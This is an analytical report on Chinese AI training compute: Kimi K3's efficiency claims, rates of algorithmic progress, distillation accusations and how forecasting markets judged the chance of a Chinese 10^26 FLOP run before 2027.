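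According to Neurohive, one of the settings Moonshot retuned was the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The central estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for K3's training compute instead assumes that K3 kept K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter. A ratio of 300 would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 700 would give 4.6 × 10^25.

Outsiders can check only part of the claim. Moonshot published K3's weights and code, so other researchers can test the new components on their own data. It did not publish the training datasets, so nobody else can repeat the comparison between the two methods or separate the effect of better data from the effect of better design. The claim also covers only pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The comparison is with K2, so it doesn't show whether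 K3 is more efficient than DeepSeek's or OpenAI's models.

If the claim is right, K3's effective compute was about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at K2's training efficiency, or 25 times K2's. Because K3's raw compute is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. K3 may therefore be roughly as capable as a model Moonshot would have trained with 10^26 FLOP and its 2025 methods.

### How fast do training methods improve?

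A gain of 2.5 times in one year is close to the long-run average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient over a decade. Its own estimate for the same period is about 3,360 times.

| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 | 2.7 |
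| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 2023 compute levels | 3,360 | 2.3 |
| The same, for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP | 20 | 1.3 |
| The same, at 2023 compute levels without the switch to transformers | About 10 | 1.25 |

The gains behind the yearly averages arrived unevenly. Developers' switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data, following the Chinchilla study, gave another factor of 3.7, and everything else that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts as working equally well at any scale gave 2.6. Developers have already made the first two changes. If no comparable discovery is coming, the historical average overstates the gains to expect over the next few years.

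More recent evidence suggests faster progress but is hard to interpret. OpenAI published a form of pretraining loss, log-perplexity, for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate with a colleague at the evaluation organisation METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so converting the change into an efficiency gain would require knowing each model's training compute.

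The online commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up, so two years of ordinary research improvements arrived at once. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains, more than absolute compute, explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Both explanations could be partly right.

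A yearly efficiency gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times is a reasonable central estimate. The true rate could be as low as 1.25, and OpenAI's data do not set an upper limit. Multiplying the central range by the growth in the largest Chinese runs, about 3.1 times a year, gives growth in effective compute of 7 to 8.4 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 13 or 14 months, compared with two years for raw compute.

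In a projection that starts from K3, a Chinese developer would complete a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in February or March 2027 that matches what K3's methods would achieve with 10^26 FLOP. The training compute itself would not pass 10^26 FLOP until August. With the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, a run would first match that level of performance in June.

### Why a short capability lag doesn't imply a large run

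Epoch AI finds that American models have held the top spot on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. K3 seems to fit this pattern. Its preliminary score of 155.5 is above the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so K3 was less than eight months behind if the two scores are on the same scale.

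Chinese training runs probably have a longer lag than this. With the same lag, a Chinese developer would have matched the compute of Grok-3, released in February 2025, by September of that year, or by April 2026 with the longest lag on record. K3 came out in July 2026 and probably used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute.

Epoch AI's table of scores and compute explains how both can be true. (It lists Grok-3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the earlier estimate of 4.6 × 10^26.)

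| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 | 135.4 to 140.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 | 132.4 to 138.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.4 | 134.2 to 141.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 145.1 to 149.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 | 141.9 to 148.4 |
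| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 | 142.8 to 147.0 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored only slightly below Grok 4, and their ranges overlap, although Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much compute. This is an extreme comparison. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI suspects that both Grok models were inefficient for their size. But GPT-5 scored 150.0, above Grok 4, with less compute (an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP), so compute and ability are only loosely related among American models too.

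*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) isolates such gains by comparing models whose compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. The four Chinese models in the table are all within that range of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their scores rose by almost nine points in eight months with almost no increase in compute. Alibaba's gain was even faster, at six points in three months between two versions of a model with the same listed compute. The later version is a reasoning model, which uses more compute on each answer, and improvements in pretraining can't explain its gain.

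### How developers with little compute keep up

According to Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up by inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more. If both sides adopt the same method, the tenfold difference in compute remains.

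Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips invent faster. Scarcity may push them towards riskier ideas that save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several influential ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for living costs.

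Copying a method is easier than inventing one. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But methods spread both to and from Chinese developers, especially when Chinese developers publish theirs. A developer that learns of a new method also still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

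Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs helps smaller developers most, and guesses that it cuts the compute they need several-fold, but by less than tenfold. The evidence is thin. Qwen2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have required several times as much pretraining compute, and scores on MATH, a mathematics test, that would have required orders of magnitude more. The gap suggests that some of the gain is limited to certain tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper bound on the savings from this method.

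Training on another model's outputs adds almost nothing to the FLOP count. About 4 billion tokens of R1's outputs can be enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability, and Epoch AI says the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Training K3 on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of its estimated total.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

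On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of large-scale training on the outputs of American models, using subscriptions bought in bulk since 2024 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance.

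That denial came from the government. We have Moonshot's side only indirectly, through its account of how it trained K3. Neurohive reports that earlier Kimi models generated the examples for K3's fine-tuning, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot built all nine of K3's teacher models itself. The earlier Kimi models could still have learned from American ones.

Moonshot's efficiency claim could be true even if the accusation of imitation is also true. The factor of 2.5 describes how well K3 predicts held-out text after pretraining, whereas imitation mostly improves what a model does after fine-tuning. So imitation would help explain K3's high test scores, but probably not much of the factor of 2.5.

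The agencies also claimed that the practice let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost as $5.6 million. But the figure is plausible for V3's final run alone. At $2 per chip-hour, it pays for 2.8 million H800-hours, and V3's 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP would require an ordinary 34% utilisation over that time. If DeepSeek did use outputs from American models, the $5.6 million omits part of the cost of developing V3's abilities, but the FLOP estimate stays the same.

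Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave Osmonbekov a different explanation: Chinese developers found forms of attention that need much less compute. This probably explains low prices better than it explains small training runs, because attention usually uses little of the training compute.

### Do better methods replace larger runs?

The case that efficiency makes a 10^26 run less likely starts from a developer with a fixed goal:

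training compute needed = effective compute needed ÷ efficiency gain

If Moonshot had wanted only the ability that 10^26 FLOP would have given it in 2025, it could have stopped at 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It could have used the chips it saved to serve customers, a pressing need for a company that had to stop taking new subscriptions. Searching for better methods also uses chips that could otherwise go to a large run.

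However, developers compete with each other, so the level of capability they aim for keeps rising. The largest training runs worldwide have been growing about fivefold a year and the largest Chinese ones about 3.1-fold. To keep a constant lag, Chinese developers' efficiency relative to their rivals' therefore has to grow about 1.6-fold a year. A one-off fourfold saving in compute from imitation would cover that difference for about three years, which would explain how the capability lag stayed short while the compute gap grew. Once a developer has used up the saving, the pressure to train larger models returns.

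Efficiency can also make a large run more attractive, because each FLOP yields more capability. The effect is stronger if new methods work best at large scale, since a developer that stays small then misses part of the gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by four times at 10^25. The historical estimates show the same pattern, with efficiency improving 20 times over a decade for tiny runs and 3,360 times for large ones.

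Moonshot's behaviour fits this second argument much better. It could have matched K2 with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by using K3's methods, but it probably spent about 25 times that on K3. Its launch announcement describes K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier", and the company says its models were the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in the technical report that if base models stay the same size, open models will become alike and fall further behind the best closed ones.

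Moonshot also treats efficiency as a way to keep scaling when good text is scarce. *Kimi K2* calls the amount a model learns per token a "critical coefficient" in scaling. In a 2026 talk, according to the Japanese site Timewell, Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin listed this token efficiency, long context and swarms of cooperating agents as the three parts of the company's scaling strategy. The last two don't require a larger pretraining run. K3.1 Pro, which has more efficient attention, seems to have continued this strategy.

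Even DeepSeek, the better example of efficiency replacing size, did not use its better methods to shrink its training runs. It has focused on processing long passages more efficiently, but V4 Pro still took perhaps 2.6 times as much compute as V3. The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting also suggests that a chip shortage limited the size of DeepSeek's models, which is different from deciding that a larger run would not be worthwhile.

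Both developers therefore used more raw compute as their methods improved, which supports the view that efficiency encourages larger runs when chips are available. But two companies are a small sample, and neither is the most likely to pass 10^26 FLOP soon. ByteDance reportedly considered its very large model because it had fallen behind Chinese competitors, which is also a reason to use more compute. A more efficient design could still keep the run below the threshold, because halving the parameters used per token also halves the FLOP count for the same training data.

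## What did forecasters predict, and which run would count?

Forecasters mostly expected a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP sooner than the public evidence now suggests. In April 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave such a run a 71% chance before 2027, and an older forecast on the site Metaculus works out to a median date of February 2026. No known Chinese run has reached that size. The two questions count different runs. Manifold's question requires a run inside China that a credible source has documented, so the answer could be "no" even if a Chinese developer passes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026.

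On Manifold, people bet play money called mana, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote its questions on Chinese training runs, including *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* and *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*. Metaculus combines its members' probability estimates, and its question *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) is about how far China would trail. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American think tank, covers a threshold ten times higher in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

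| Question | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: 10^25 in China before 2025 | 77% (9 traders) | Run probably happened, but was poorly documented by the deadline |
| Manifold: 10^25 in China before 2027 | 82% in April 2025 (5 traders) | Pangu Ultra probably qualifies |
| Manifold: 10^26 in China before 2027 | 71% in April 2026 (13 traders) | No known run qualifies |
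| Metaculus: lag between a Western and a Chinese 10^26 model | Median 11.6 months (14 forecasters) | More than 21 months, with no known Chinese run |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: non-US model of 10^27 before June 2027 | 55% in December 2025 | Kimi K3 used about 3% of that compute |

These are small groups, and the Manifold bets are tiny. By 9 May 2026 the price of the 10^26 question had risen slightly to 73%, still with 13 traders, who had traded 539 mana in total. According to a comment on Manifold, one of them moved the price from 65% to 70% with a bet of 25 mana. The site advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but an average over all its markets is weak evidence about the accuracy of one with so little trading.

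### How far behind the West?

From June 2023 to January 2025, Metaculus took forecasts on the lag. The median was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. Forecasters gave a 0.5% chance to a lag of more than five years.

The US government never certified a starting date for the count. A Metaculus question on the same 10^26 threshold, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), stood at 90% when Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such runs. Grok-3, released a month later, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Counting from its release, the forecast's lower quartile falls in early September 2025, its median in early February 2026 and its upper quartile in late June 2026.

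Unless a Chinese developer has kept a run secret, the true lag is therefore in the top quarter of the forecast. Even with a good forecast, one result in four should fall there, so this one is only mild evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic about China. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) thought OpenAI had probably done a pretraining run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, using 100,000 H100s for four months. If so, the lag is longer than counting from Grok-3 suggests, and the forecast was further off.

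Forecasters could have taken a warning from the history of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at least towards the end. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubao-pro followed 14 months after GPT-4, if its compute estimate is right, and Pangu Ultra 25 months after. A 25-month lag after Grok-3 would put the first Chinese 10^26 run in March 2027, close to the April 2027 date from extrapolating Pangu Ultra's compute.

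An earlier forecast was much more accurate. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) used a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The 14 forecasters' median date was 3 July 2024, with the middle half between 29 February and 5 November 2024. The question resolved on 28 May 2024, five weeks before the median.

However, Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-4, released in January 2024, was trained with almost six times the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, a Chinese developer had passed the threshold before the forecast's lower-quartile date, and the forecasters came closer to predicting when the evidence would appear than when the run would happen.

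The least successful Metaculus forecast was for the difference in compute between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries at the start of 2030. The 24 forecasters gave a median of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper quartile of 2.7 × 10^26. The difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K3 is already about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A median that low makes sense only if forecasters expected training runs to stay near GPT-4's size or expected China to nearly catch up.

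The forecasts on the RAND question also look too optimistic. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, the consensus probability for a non-US developer was 55% in mid-December 2025 and 56% in late January 2026, when it was 86% for a US developer. "Non-US" includes every other country, so the implied chance for China could not have been higher than the non-US figure, though a Chinese company was an obvious candidate.

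A 10^27 FLOP run completed in 90 days would take about 430,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, roughly half the computing power that Pilz and Khan attribute to ByteDance's Seed division. If the largest Chinese run grows 3.1-fold a year from Kimi K3, it will reach 10^27 FLOP around August 2029, more than two years after RAND's deadline. The middle estimate for ByteDance's reported model is 8% of the 10^27 threshold.

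### The forecast behind AI 2027

Dean's *Compute Forecast* supplements *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the scenario, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power through smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the leading edge.

That share still looks about right. Dean assumed that Chinese developers used all the chips owned by China's four largest technology companies, plus half of those owned outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. His ownership shares for 2024 put this at about 14% of the world total, a third of it abroad. Pilz and Khan also estimate that about a third will be abroad in December 2026. A second *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe, compares two estimates of China's share.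 The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes 11% for 2026, and Epoch AI's data on chip owners gives 11.5%. Epoch's figure is a share of electrical power. It probably overstates China's share of computing speed, because Chinese chips do less arithmetic per watt.

Even an accurate forecast of chips is a poor guide to the largest training run. Dean estimated that China devoted 3% of the world's computing power to developing advanced AI in late 2024 (elsewhere he says 2%). He counted 8.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so 3% is about 255,000, or six times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. By that measure, China could have done the run two years ago, but its developers did not because the chips belonged to competing companies that used them for many purposes.

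*AI 2027* assumes that the Chinese government solves this problem by nationalising AI research in 2026 and sending most new chips to one site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its summary puts the site's share of the world's AI computing power at 10%, similar to that of a leading American laboratory. If the world stock at the end of 2026 matches Dean's projection, that share would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in roughly a day at 30% utilisation.

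Nothing like it is publicly known. Horinger, one of the largest Chinese sites that outsiders have been able to assess, has about 2% of that capacity. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are still separate companies competing for chips and customers.

*AI 2027* had the leading American company training a 10^27 FLOP model by May 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that growth in American developers' computing power was mostly on pace with the scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, though it was very unsure because companies now disclose so little.

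#### Did it neglect Chinese chip production?

Critics objected that Dean's forecast barely considers how many chips China can make. That description is accurate. In his production section, he models the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market follows similar trends. He mentions Chinese manufacturing only in a few sentences about who owns the world's chips.

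The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that Chinese chip production would not grow quickly enough to matter by 2027. It argued that Huawei's good chips depended on wafers from TSMC and that its domestic manufacturer, SMIC, was far behind. It also noted that Huawei's newest system needed about twice as much chip and memory area as Nvidia's to match its performance.

Their global comparison has held up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. They were less accurate about the cause, since memory now limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do.

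For the 10^26 threshold, however, the critics have the better case. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at about 880,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps nine times what reached the mainland as licensed H200s. That is tiny compared with Nvidia's output but about 20 times what one such run needs. Forecasters can therefore safely leave out Huawei's chips when comparing national totals, but not when predicting a single 10^26 run inside China.

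The reply also seems to have overestimated how much computing power individual Chinese companies had. It put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced computing power at "barely 1%". On Dean's figures for late 2024, that would be up to 85,000 H100-equivalents, but according to the leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder, the company had about 20,000 in May 2026.

### What Manifold's question requires

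The title of the Manifold question asks whether a run will exceed 10^26 FLOP in China before 2027. Its detailed conditions are stricter:

- The run took place in China, and the report of it specifies this.
- The report comes from a credible source, such as a recognised news outlet, a government or an academic paper, and anyone can check it.
- The report gives a clear and valid calculation of the FLOP count.

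All of this has to be public before 1 January 2027. The question resolves "no" if no such report appears by then, or if a credible source later debunks the report. If reports conflict, the question resolves according to the consensus of credible sources, or as "ambiguous" if there is no consensus. Barnett's questions about 10^25 use the same conditions.

The conditions do not specify whether reinforcement learning after pretraining belongs to the same run, or whether Hong Kong counts as China, so someone has to judge these cases. They also describe FLOP as a measure of computer performance, which is really FLOP/s, although the method they suggest (speed multiplied by time) is correct. On the older question about 10^25 before 2025, a user asked Barnett whether GLM-4 counted, and Manifold still showed the question as unresolved in June 2025, months after its deadline.

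RAND's rules differ on almost every point. A developer's statement counts as evidence or, failing that, Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence label. The organisation's country matters, not the location of the chips. The model has to be published before the deadline, but the administrators will wait for an estimate of its compute. Metaculus' question refers to a "Chinese actor", which also suggests that the chips' location doesn't matter. It is scheduled to resolve in January 2030, which leaves years for evidence to emerge.

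Manifold's rules tend to err by excluding real runs that nobody documented in time. RAND's rules, if applied to 10^26, could instead count a run that never reached the threshold. For example, if Epoch AI gave Qwen4-Max a "Speculative" estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, RAND's administrators would accept it, although the true figure could plausibly be as low as 4 × 10^24.

### Five runs against the conditions

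The table applies Manifold's conditions to four existing models or kinds of model and one run that may not exist. "Doubtful" means the answer would depend on how strictly the person resolving the question read the conditions.

| Run | In China? | Credible source? | Valid calculation? | Counts for 10^25? | Counts for 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, too small |
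| Doubao-pro | Unknown | Yes | Result public, inputs not | Doubtful | No, too small |
| A Qwen model trained in Southeast Asia | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Probably, at least in part | Yes | Token count missing | Doubtful | No, too small |
| An undisclosed ByteDance run above 10^26 | Unknown | No | No | No | No |

Pangu Ultra is the best candidate for the 10^25 threshold. Huawei published the parameter and token counts needed to calculate its training compute. The estimate relies on the company's own figures and exceeds the threshold by only 7%, but Epoch AI reached the same result. The main evidence that the run took place in China is its cluster of 8,192 Huawei chips, which is very unlikely to have been anywhere else. A very strict reader might still want a report that states the location.

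Huawei published these figures in April 2025, the same month that five traders put the chance at 82%. Either the traders had not noticed the paper or they doubted it would meet the conditions. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has since become a second candidate trained on domestic chips, although its estimated training compute is almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

Doubao-pro was probably the larger run, but the case for counting it is weaker because readers can't follow the calculation behind Epoch AI's compute estimate. ByteDance has also trained models abroad, and nobody has reported where it trained this one. Neither point would matter under RAND's rules, where an Epoch AI estimate for a Chinese company is enough.

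Doubao-pro and GLM-4 both came out before 2025, so at least one Chinese developer had probably passed 10^25 FLOP by the deadline of the earliest Manifold question. But neither model had the documentation that the question required, and Pangu Ultra came out a little over three months after the deadline, so a trader could have correctly predicted the run and still lost the bet.

A Qwen model trained in Southeast Asia fails the first condition, regardless of its size or how well Alibaba documents it. According to press reports from late 2025, Alibaba was training its newest models there. A run split between countries is harder to judge. If Alibaba used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining in Malaysia and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning in China, the model's total training compute would pass 10^26. But only about a quarter of that compute would have been used in China, so most readers would probably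 resolve the question "no".

Kimi K3 very probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but it does not clearly meet the conditions even for that threshold. Its active parameter count is public, but Moonshot AI did not disclose the number of training tokens, the number and type of chips, or the chip-hours, so both standard formulas are missing an input. Outside estimates, such as Cunningham's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, have to assume a value for what is missing.

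The location of the K3 run is also uncertain. James (2026), in Tom's Hardware, infers from Moonshot's disclosures that the company used export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from a second, unnamed supplier. Nvidia makes its export-grade chips for the Chinese market, which suggests that at least some of the work took place in China. But Moonshot can also use Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, and it has not published how it divided the work.

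An undisclosed ByteDance run would not count, even if it used 2×10^26 FLOP on chips in Inner Mongolia. A newspaper report of a 10-trillion-parameter model, trained in China and finished in December, would not meet the conditions without either the active parameter and token counts or the chips, hours and utilisation. ByteDance has little reason to publish those figures within days of finishing and, judging by its earlier large models, might never do so. Metaculus's lag question could still be settled by evidence that surfaced in 2027 or 2028.

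### Why traders gave 10^26 such a high chance

Two traders explained their bets on the 10^26 question in some detail, one for "no" and one for "yes". Manifold marks both traders' orders as automated, so software may have written the explanations. The explanations are still worth examining because the market is so thin that these two traders' bets account for much of the price.

The first forecaster bought "no" in spring 2026, when the price was 86%, and gave three reasons. The largest known domestic run was DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP; the threshold was 33 times higher, and only nine months remained. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek were increasingly training in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run would not count. Developers might never publish enough detail about a run on Huawei chips, and Huawei's software had not been shown to reach the utilisation needed at this scale.

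The premise about DeepSeek-V3 was wrong. Pangu Ultra had used three times as much compute on Chinese chips, and Huawei had published the figures a year earlier, so the gap was about nine times, not 33. The trader also treated V3's compute as the Chinese level in spring 2026, when the model was more than a year old and developers had since been buying chips and planning larger runs.

Correcting the premise weakens the case for "no", but the evidence still favors it. The growth trend from Pangu Ultra stays below 10^26 FLOP through the end of 2026, and Kimi K3, the largest well-documented run since the comment, was also below that threshold.

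The point about offshore training is stronger now, because most of the licensed H200s had to stay outside the mainland when the chips finally reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and ByteDance may be using Blackwells abroad. The reporting problem has also proved real, since K3's token count is missing and the stories about ByteDance's model are unverified.

The remark about utilisation is only partly right. Huawei reported 52% utilisation for Pangu Ultra on 8,192 chips, while Meituan's figures imply about 18% on 50,000 chips. Slower links between chips are one likely cause of low utilisation. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of the network in Huawei's CloudMatrix system at less than half that of Nvidia's NVLink. A run can still pass 10^26 FLOP at low utilisation, but it needs more chips or more time, which makes it more expensive and less likely.

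What is strange is the trader's own estimate of about 68%. The question resolves "yes" only if a large enough run happens, it happens in China, and someone documents it properly before the deadline. The probability is the product of three numbers:

P(yes) = P(run above 10^26) × P(in China, given the run) × P(documented in time, given both)

To get 68%, the three probabilities would have to average about 88%. That is hard to reconcile with the trader calling the first gap "massive" and giving good reasons to doubt the other two. The trader seems to have started from the market price and subtracted a little, although the arguments justified a much lower figure.

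The second trader put the probability at 75% and bought "yes", correcting an earlier "no" position that it attributed to a software error. Its main argument was that DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B were at 15% to 30% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a three- to sevenfold increase would be enough. But the trader's figure for V3, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is 3.3% of the threshold and would need a thirtyfold increase. Its figure for Qwen-2.5, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, matches the estimate that Epoch AI made from test scores to check that method. The true figure is about half that, or 8% of the threshold.

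The trader then applied the worldwide growth rate of about five times a year. Starting from V3's compute in December 2024, even that rate would give only about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. The Chinese rate of 3.1 times a year would give 3.3 × 10^25, very close to the central estimate for K3. The trader also cited how closely Chinese laboratories follow the American frontier, but they have kept that lag in ability short with far smaller training runs.

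Its remaining argument was that the Future Network Test Facility, a distributed computing network across 40 Chinese cities that opened in December 2025, could get around the limits of any single site. The network could help a developer that has enough chips spread across several sites, but it adds no chips. Joining just the zones at Horinger for a very large run would already require substantial network capacity. Training across dozens of cities would require either far more than that or a method that exchanges updates much less often, and no Chinese developer has reported using such a method for a run near this size.
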